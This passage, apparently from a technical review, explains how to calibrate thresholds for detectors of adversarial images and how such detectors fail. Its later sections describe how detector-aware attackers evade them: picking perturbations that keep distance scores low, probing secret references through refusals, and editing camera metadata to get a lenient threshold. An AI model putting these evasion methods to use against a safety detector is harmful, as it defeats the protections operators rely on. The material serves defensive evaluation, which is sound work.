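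These errors don't average out as more images arrive, because the detector compares every image with the same calibration scores. An operator whose calibration set happens to give a false alarm rate of 8% will keep that rate until they replace the set.

A lower target false-alarm rate requires more calibration images. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the rule to language-model classifiers, found that results varied widely with 100 calibration examples and a 1% target, and recommends at least 1,000. With 100 images, the threshold for a 1% target is the largest calibration score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 2% if none of the 100 images comes from the highest-scoring 2% of clean images, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 images, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% is about 0.5%.

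An operator who needs more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. With 199 images, using the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th gives about a 97% chance that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. The average rate falls to 2.5%, but the detector misses more attacks. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports a confidence bound with each threshold and suggests adding calibration samples until the bound is tight enough. Its samples are easy to produce because they come from image generators, but a camera operator may have to wait for new photographs.

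Adversarial images in the calibration set usually cause the opposite error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers tend to make the rule raise too few alarms. If the ten highest of the 199 scores belong to adversarial images, then the threshold, the 190th smallest score, comes from an adversarial image, and no clean calibration image scores above it. The false positive rate falls to about 0.5% or less, but the detector misses every attack that scores below this higher threshold.

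### Why references can't serve as calibration images

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gives an example of a threshold set on the wrong images. He studied pictures altered so heavily that people can't recognise them, although the model still labels them correctly. One of his detectors measured Mahalanobis distance, with a separate estimate of how much the images in each class vary. When he set the threshold on the same images he had used to fit the detector, it flagged every altered picture, but also 77% of clean images it had not seen before. When he recalibrated it on separate clean images, the false positive rate fell to about 4%, but the detector no longer appeared to resist attacks designed to evade it.

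A detector adapts to accidental details of the images it is fitted on, so it gives those images lower scores than other clean images. This problem is extreme for a minimum-distance detector, because each reference is at distance zero from itself. If the operator calibrates on the references, every score is zero, the threshold is zero, and the detector blocks every new image that isn't an exact copy of a reference. The calibration images therefore must not include any references.

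Near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video, can cause the same error on a smaller scale. If half of the calibration images have a near-duplicate among the references, their scores are close to zero, and the highest 5% of all scores are the highest 10% of the other half's scores. A threshold set for 5% would then flag about 10% of new images that have no near-duplicate among the references. Keeping all images from the same recording session, product batch or user in one set is safer than assigning images individually at random.

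The operator also has to choose the distance, the references and k before calibrating. Trying several versions and keeping the one that looks best on the calibration set fits the detector to that set too.

Correct calibration controls false alarms but doesn't make a detector better at separating clean images from altered ones. Borji's closest equivalent to a minimum-distance detector uses cosine distance to the nearest training images. It had a false positive rate of 5% and flagged none of the altered pictures, even though they weren't designed to evade it. In *ConformalGuard*, keeping the false positive rate at 1% reduced the detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4% when GPT-4o supplied the scores.

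### Thresholds chosen with adversarial images

Some detectors set the threshold using clean and adversarial scores together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, followed the principle of Otsu's method, which divides a set of values into two groups whose averages are as far apart as possible, taking the sizes of the groups into account. In symbols, it maximises

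w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of the values in each group and μ₀ and μ₁ are the group averages.

The score was the similarity between an image's activations at several layers and the average activations of the closest class. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the chosen threshold was 0.6855 and the method detected 80.28% of the attacks. The paper doesn't give a false positive rate, but it must be at least 9%, because accuracy on clean images fell from 92.03% to 82.77% and only flagged images can lose their correct label. The system relabels those images using the middle layers and leaves the model's answer unchanged for the rest.

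Otsu's method has no target false-alarm rate, and its threshold depends on the mix of clean and adversarial images. For the nine invented scores used earlier to explain detection rates, it puts the threshold between 0.12 and 0.16, which flags one of the five clean images. If it is given only the five clean scores, it still splits them into two groups, with the threshold between 0.10 and 0.12, and flags two of the five.

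*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* describes a similar mistake in a deepfake detection competition. The researchers added a rule that caught 16.5% of the fakes in their calibration set but wrongly flagged 19.6% of the real images. The rule looked like a clear gain because the set had 5,000 fakes and only 2,000 real images, so it caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real images. In the competition, the system correctly classified only 43% and 57% of the images in two sets of real pictures. The researchers concluded that they should have compared rates instead of counts.

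### Why published LPIPS cut-offs don't work as thresholds

A detection threshold depends on how far clean images lie from their nearest reference, so a number taken from the LPIPS literature cannot replace calibration. Asghar and colleagues supply the rule of thumb with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) cites earlier work for the claim that people can see a difference above 0.5. All three numbers describe when a person would notice that two images differ. If clean images average 0.50 from their nearest reference, as in the earlier example of a loosely matching store, a threshold of 0.5 blocks half of them and a threshold of 0.3 blocks nearly all of them.

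The cut-offs are too high when the original is on file. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for an attack limited to 8/255, so even a threshold of 0.2 would miss most such attacks. Saving the clean image as a nearly lossless JPEG produced a distance of only 0.006, so a much lower threshold could work if the images undergo no other changes. But a harmless two-pixel crop followed by resizing produced a distance of 0.074, slightly more than the attack did.

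The cut-offs are also unreliable guides to visibility. *R-LPIPS* found an attack that changed no colour value by more than 0.05 but moved nearly all test images beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5. The paper calls such changes nearly imperceptible, but they may be more visible than that, since participants in the human study described earlier often noticed L∞ attacks of only 8/255 (about 0.031). In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions of an attack with the same budget had average distances of about 0.24 and 0.38, on opposite sides of the 0.3 cut-off, although SSIM was about 0.96 for both. *RAID* warns against treating a low LPIPS value as proof that a change is invisible.

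### Compressed images

A detector that works well on clean test images can fail on clean images that have passed through ordinary software. The deepfake study tested a purification-based score, which measures how much a deepfake detector's output changes after a median filter is applied to the image. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which destroys the fine patterns that attacks often rely on.

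With one deepfake detector, the score separated attacked images from unattacked AI-generated ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the researchers compared the attacked images with real photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 80, the AUROC fell to 0.834. For a combination of two detectors, the AUROC was 0.530, barely better than chance.

This score requires the protected model's output and does not measure distance to a reference. But compression can also cause false alarms in a minimum-distance detector, because it changes fine detail across the whole picture. The same study provides more direct evidence, as it also measured the Mahalanobis distance from each image to the nearer of two class averages, one for real and one for AI-generated images. The AUROC for attacked images against clean JPEGs at quality 80 was 0.182 with one network and 0.072 with another, which means the compressed clean photographs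 were usually farther from the nearer average than the attacked images were.

LPIPS may give fewer false alarms on JPEG-compressed images. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, JPEG compression produced low LPIPS distances even when it left obvious flaws. But the paper compared each image with its own original, not with other clean images.

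### Separate thresholds for different cameras

The deepfake study also shows how much an overall false positive rate can hide. The detector mentioned earlier, which almost always flagged low-quality JPEGs, had these false positive rates at a single threshold:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
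| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The overall false alarm rate is about 27%. Images with a quality below 60 make up a fifth of the images but cause 58% of the false alarms. The researchers suggest calibrating separately for each quality group, but they didn't test this.

When clean scores differ between cameras, setting a separate threshold for each one can make detection more even. Suppose half of the images come from a good camera whose clean scores average 0.10, and half from a poor one whose clean scores average 0.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. A shared threshold with an overall false positive rate of 5% would be about 0.226. All the false alarms would come from the poor camera, where 10% of clean images would be flagged. If an attack adds 0.06 to every score, the detector would catch 96% of attacks on images from the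 poor camera and almost none on images from the good one. With thresholds of 0.133 for the good camera and 0.233 for the poor one, it would catch 91% of attacks on images from each, and both cameras would have a false positive rate of 5%.

If each camera has its own threshold, each also needs its own calibration set, so 200 cameras at 1,000 images each require 200,000 images. The detector must also know which camera took the picture. A fixed camera can be identified by its own secure connection, but anyone uploading to a website can edit the camera name stored in the file, or compress an altered image heavily, to get a more lenient threshold.

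### Drift

Even a well-calibrated threshold can become outdated as lamps age, lenses get dirty or users buy new phones. A store of closely matching references can reveal smaller attacks, but it needs recalibrating more often because the same shift in scores causes more false alarms. In the earlier invented stores, the standard deviation of the clean scores was 0.005 with closely matching references and 0.05 with loosely matching ones. If a new lamp adds 0.01 to every score, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 64% with the close matches, but only to about 7% with the loose ones.

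Switching to a different kind of image can have a similar effect. The SAEgis paper also tests a simpler detector that compares an image's activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were adversarial, was nearly perfect on the type of image used to set it up but averaged about 70% on other types, such as medical images. Half of the test images were clean, so if the detector caught every attack, it flagged about 43% of the clean images. SAEgis itself stayed above 90% precision in most cases, but 90% precision could still mean a false positive rate of about 10%, five times the target.

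*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which looks for false sensor data, reviews methods for measurements that change over time. Some research shows that the ordinary quantile rule still works for many such series, with a weaker guarantee. Other methods adjust the threshold continually. In a simple version with a 1% target, the detector raises the threshold by 0.99 of a small step after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.01 of that step after each clean image it accepts. These changes balance when 1% of clean images cause alarms. The method requires someone to check the flagged images to identify the false alarms.

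If attacks are rare, the share of images the detector flags is almost equal to its false positive rate, so the operator can notice drift by tracking that share, without checking any images. If a detector that normally flags about 100 of 10,000 images a day suddenly flags 300, either the clean images have changed or a large attack is under way.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the adversarial images. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 clean images, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

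On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same detector would have a precision of almost 99%. Such test sets are common in research, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in a service where attacks are rare. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

For half of the alarms to come from adversarial images at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean image in 11,110. The finite-sample rule requires at least 11,109 calibration images to set a threshold for that rate. This higher threshold would probably also reduce the detection rate.

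*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are false) instead of the false positive rate. In the example, that share is about 99%. These methods process many inputs together, so they suit a nightly check of stored uploads better than a detector that must judge each image before inference.

### What to do with flagged images

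At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 28 hours to review the 10,089 alarms in the example. The reviewer can label each picture without spotting the attacker's change, which may be invisible, and the service can use that label instead of the model's.

*ConformalGuard* recommends that people review every input when a system is new and has few calibration examples. Their review also provides trustworthy clean images for calibration.

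Reviewed images should go back into the calibration pool even if the detector flagged them. If the operator recalibrates only on images that the detector accepted, the highest clean scores are missing. With a 5% target, the first recalibration lowers the threshold until the detector also flags 5% of the images that used to pass, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to 9.75%. A second recalibration raises it to 14.3%. Calibrating on a random sample of all incoming images avoids this problem. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, the few attacks in the sample barely move the threshold, although an attacker who can submit large numbers of images could still raise it.

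## Attackers who know how the detector works

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. A detector-aware attack has to make the protected model give a wrong label while keeping the minimum-distance score at or below the threshold.

How easily an attacker can evade the detector depends on what they know. If they know the distance measure, they can calculate how far each change moves an image and prefer changes that move it only a little. The score then can't rise by much, whatever the references are. If they also have the references, they can compute the score and start from an original that scores low. Knowing the threshold helps least, because any threshold with a false positive rate below 50% lies above the median clean score, so an altered image that scores no higher than the median will pass. In practice the attacker may know a lot,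 since LPIPS and CLIP are public, as are any references taken from a public image collection.

A detector's success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph are within the perturbation budget and get a wrong label, and 990 of them score above the detector's threshold. The detector catches 99% of attacks that pick one of the 1,000 at random, but it never catches an attacker who computes the scores and picks one of the other ten. Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that researchers have broken many published detectors with attacks designed for them. The vast majority of the 14 detectors he surveyed had been tested only against fixed attacks.

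A low detection rate can also make attacks look more successful than they are, because an attack that passes the detector may no longer fool the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of attacks that fool the model by the share of those that the detector misses. If 60% of attacks fool the model and the detector misses half of those, 30% of all attacks succeed.

### Heavily altered images

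Borji tested evasion on the unrecognisable pictures described earlier, which the model still labels correctly. His main detector measured Mahalanobis distance in the activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on separate clean images. It flagged every picture from the original attack but none once the attack was designed to account for the distance, and at least 99% of those pictures kept their label. The changes were no smaller than in the original attack, with an L2 size of about 12.

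Attacks that put too much weight on evasion kept the label in only 11% of cases. The detector flagged none of those images either, so its detection rate doesn't distinguish a nearly perfect attack from one that mostly fails.

Other distances computed from the classifier's activations did no better. The detection rate of a detector with a separate estimate of variation for each class fell from 95% to 0%, even though the attack targeted only the main detector. A detector that used an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the pictures, but an attack aimed at both layers reduced the detection rate of all three detectors to 0%. Adversarial training of the classifier didn't help. Detection again fell from 100% to 0%, and every attack succeeded.

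These results don't transfer directly to ordinary adversarial images, because an ordinary attacker has far less room to adjust the image. An L2 change of 12 is 24 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and is easy to see. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% for clean images to 9% for images with changes of this size.

An ordinary attacker needs a wrong label as well as a low score, whereas Borji's attack had to keep the right label. His two goals probably supported each other, because activations close to those of clean images in the original class should help with both. The main detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images, but Borji didn't test a version of PGD designed to evade the detector.

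### Nearest-neighbour scores under ordinary attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* provides more relevant figures. Its detector compares an image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It then uses 43 numbers to summarise the similarities and how they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images turns these numbers into the final score.

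The researchers compared this detector with the four scores that GeoDetect uses. They attacked CLIP with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a warping attack, adapting the attacks to each detector separately. The table gives the average AUROC over the three attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
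| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Response profiles | 0.793 | 0.838 |

If clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the nearest-neighbour figures imply that a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 17% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 23% on STL-10. The response-profile detector would catch about 31% and 40%. Its AUROC had averaged about 0.99 on both collections against versions of the three attacks that did not take the detector into account, in tests with a closely related version of CLIP.

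The study does not report matching figures for the nearest-neighbour score against attackers who are unaware of the detector. GeoDetect's version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.997 against attacks on CLIP's image embedding, so the drop when attackers know about the detector is probably large, but that experiment used different images and attack settings. Warping was the hardest of the three attacks for the nearest-neighbour score to detect, with an AUROC of only 0.632 on CIFAR-10.

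The researchers don't report how many of the adapted attacks still fooled CLIP, so some of the images that escaped detection may have been harmless. They also give few details of the adaptation, and a stronger attack might lower all of these figures. This matters most when comparing detectors. An attack has to work through many more steps to lower the response-profile score than to lower a distance, so part of the response-profile detector's lead may come from facing a weaker attack.

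All five detectors also used embeddings from the same CLIP model that the attacks targeted. A detector that uses a separate network may well be easier to evade, because a change that fools the protected model won't necessarily move the other network's embedding far.

### Distances that resist attack

LPIPS is a neural network, so small changes to an image can distort the distances it computes. *R-LPIPS* describes changes of at most 0.05 to each colour value that push nearly all test images beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from their originals. This is a serious weakness in a copyright filter, which looks for uploads that closely match a protected picture, because someone trying to get a copy past the filter wants the distance to be large.

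An attacker who wants to evade a minimum-distance detector needs an altered image that is close to at least one reference. A change that inflates LPIPS makes the image easier to catch, so it isn't evidence that an attacker can evade the detector. Somebody could still use such changes to make harmless images that the detector blocks, and so flood the operator with false alarms.

The same sensitivity could also help an attacker evade the detector, since a change that moves an image further can lower its score further. Lowering the score is harder than increasing the distance from the original, because almost any change moves the image away from its original but only particular changes bring it closer to a reference. *R-LPIPS* doesn't test how much an attacker could lower the score.

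It does test attacks that stay within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The targets were two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to withstand such attacks. With a limit of 0.5, the stronger of two attacks reduced their accuracy to 9.8% and 2.1%. An attacker can therefore fool even hardened models while limiting the same distance that the detector measures. But 0.5 is a generous limit, ten times the standard deviation of the clean scores in the earlier example of loosely matching references, so these attacks might still raise the score enough for the detector to flag them.

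R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS network but learns new channel weights from human judgements of attacked images. On pictures produced by neural networks, attacks limited to 8/255 reduced ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to between 68% and 70%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to between 74% and 75%. The images that ordinary LPIPS placed more than 0.5 from their originals were much closer to them under R-LPIPS, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. The evidence for R-LPIPS's robustness comes only from tests, whereas the design of LipSim, described earlier, provably limits how much a pixel change can alter its distance.

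A robust distance hardly reacts to small changes, so an attacker can't lower the score by much, but the attack also barely raises it. A detector that uses an ordinary distance may catch attackers who don't know how it works and miss those who do, while one that uses a robust distance may miss both.

A robust distance could still improve detection if it reduced the differences between clean images more than it reduced the effect of an attack. For instance, it might ignore sensor noise and light compression, which would allow a much lower threshold. Detection depends on the size of an attack relative to the spread of the clean scores, and neither *R-LPIPS* nor LipSim compares the two. When the attacks on the two hardened classifiers had to stay within 0.5 in R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, accuracy fell to 0.2% and 0.0%. This is partly because R-LPIPS gives smaller values for the same change, which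 makes the limit looser, but it also shows that images can remain fairly close in a robust distance and still fool a model.

### Training the detector on aware attacks

Another reply is to train the detector on attacks that target it. Moayeri and Feizi tried this with their linear rule for SimCLR embeddings. They took ImageNet images that were already adversarial and altered them again, within an L2 budget of 2.0, so that the detector would label them clean. The original detector still caught 39.25% of them. After 20 rounds of training on such images, together with extra altered copies of the clean ones, it caught 71.70%. (The caption of the results table defines this figure the other way round, but the text makes clear that higher is better.)

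The training used 25 examples of each of eight attacks and took about fifteen minutes. Overall accuracy on ordinary clean and adversarial images hardly changed, at 73.2% before training and 73.6% after.

The result may not hold against other kinds of attack, because Moayeri and Feizi tested only one detector-aware attack, of the same type as the one they had trained on. They also report no false positive rate alongside the 71.70%. Since the detector misclassified about a quarter of ordinary images, it may well flag many clean ones.

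Because a minimum-distance detector has no learned rule to retrain, its operator could only adjust the distance metric, as R-LPIPS does, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

### Secret references

An operator might keep the reference images secret and hope that attackers can't predict the score. Borji tested something similar. Besides the detector that the attack targeted, he fitted a second one to a different set of clean images, which the attack never used. The second detector's detection rate also fell from 100% to 0%.

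Keeping the reference images secret might protect a minimum-distance detector more than this test suggests. A Mahalanobis detector depends on averages over many images, which are almost the same for any two large samples of the same kind of picture. A minimum distance depends on individual images, so an attacker with the wrong references may estimate it less accurately. The difference between the detectors should be greatest for a small set of unusual pictures, such as an operator's own photographs of machine parts, and smallest for a large set of common ones.

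Keeping the references secret offers no protection against an attack that barely changes the image as measured by the detector's distance. Drawing a new random batch of references for each input, as GeoDetect does, has the same limitation. Secrecy helps only if the attack has to change the image a lot by that measure, and if the attacker can't learn about the references by submitting images and seeing which ones the system refuses.

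### Detection with a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. It relies on the margin, the gap between the model's score for its top label and its score for the runner-up. Suppose a change of L2 size ε can alter the model's list of scores by at most Lε, also measured in L2. The margin can then change by at most √2·Lε. To produce a wrong label, an attack first has to use up the clean image's margin, and only what remains can build a margin for the wrong label. So

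margin of the altered image ≤ √2·Lε − margin of the clean image

If L is 1 and the budget is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.42 minus the clean image's margin. A clean margin of 0.30 therefore leaves the wrong label a margin of at most 0.12. The detector has no access to the clean margin, but a margin is never negative, so refusing every image with a margin of 0.42 or less catches every successful attack within the budget.

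Many clean images also have small margins, which causes false positives. On a CIFAR-10 network designed to have a known L, the guaranteed version had a false positive rate of 10.5% at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at the usual budget of 0.5, and 95% at a budget of 1.0. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the budget, and a standard 8/255 attack can exceed all three of these budgets.

Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.1, their detectors rejected every attack they tested and about 30% of clean images. The guarantee covered only about three quarters of the attacks, because the estimate was sometimes too low for the proof to apply. They also tested an attack designed to make the wrong label's margin as large as possible. None of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, and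 at most 2.8% did on ImageNet.

This method can't run before inference, and it uses no reference images. A minimum-distance detector could offer a comparable guarantee only if the model gives every image within τ of a reference the same label as that reference. The detector passes only those images, so an attacker couldn't get any other label past it. Voráček and Hein's proof, mentioned earlier, establishes this condition for some CIFAR-10 images at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. An operator could use only those images as references, with a threshold no higher than 0.5, but the detector would probably block many clean inputs that had no reference nearby.

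The attacker could still try to move an image of one class within range of a reference from another. If that is also impossible, each accepted image can take the label of its nearest reference. The detector would then amount to a robust classifier, and the system would no longer need the model's labels.

### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr proved a general version of this connection. His argument treats the detector and the protected model as one system and has four steps:

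1. Call the system robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either blocks or correctly labels every altered copy within ε. A false alarm on x therefore counts as a failure.
2. Now let an attacker alter x by at most ε/2, producing x′. If the system accepts x′, its label is correct by step 1.
3. If the system blocks x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it.
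4. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The system accepts it, so by step 1 its label is correct.

The search therefore turns a detector robust at 8/255 into a classifier robust at 4/255, on at least as large a share of images. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The option to refuse an image can therefore double the perturbation size a system withstands, but this argument is no reason to expect a larger gain.

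Step 4 requires the measure that limits the attacker to satisfy the triangle inequality. L∞ and L2 satisfy it, and so does the square root of LPIPS. The usual measure of a visible patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not, so the proof does not cover patches. The detector's own distance does not need to satisfy the triangle inequality.

The proof's main limit is computational. It describes exactly how to build a robust classifier, but for a deep network the search in step 3 would take too long for anyone to run it. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still believe that detection is easier than robust classification in practice.

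Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each image. Classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data instead. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can already label every attacked training image correctly, but they fail on many new ones. His construction needs no additional training data. He concedes that this evidence doesn't settle the question, so he uses the theorem to check whether a claim is plausible, not to prove that robust detection is impossible.

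The check subtracts the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the model's error rate on clean images from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the system's claimed robust accuracy and, by the theorem, on the accuracy of a classifier at half the attack budget. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was at least 75% for L2 attacks of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with at least 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time. Either their developers had made a major unreported breakthrough in classification, or their tests had missed stronger attacks.

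Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector reached 37% at 8/255.

An operator can apply the same check to a minimum-distance detector. Suppose the detector has a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, misses 5% of attacks at 8/255, and protects a model with a 5% error rate. If those figures held against every possible attack within the budget, they would imply a classifier with at least 85% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. Classifiers have improved since then, and the RobustBench model mentioned earlier keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, so the claim would be less surprising today, but it would still need a strong detector-aware test.

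The check raises less doubt when the store contains the original of every input. A minimum-distance detector can be very robust in that case, but so can a classifier that copies the label of the nearest reference. When the references are other clean images, the nearest one often has the wrong label, so a claim of robust detection needs much stronger evidence.
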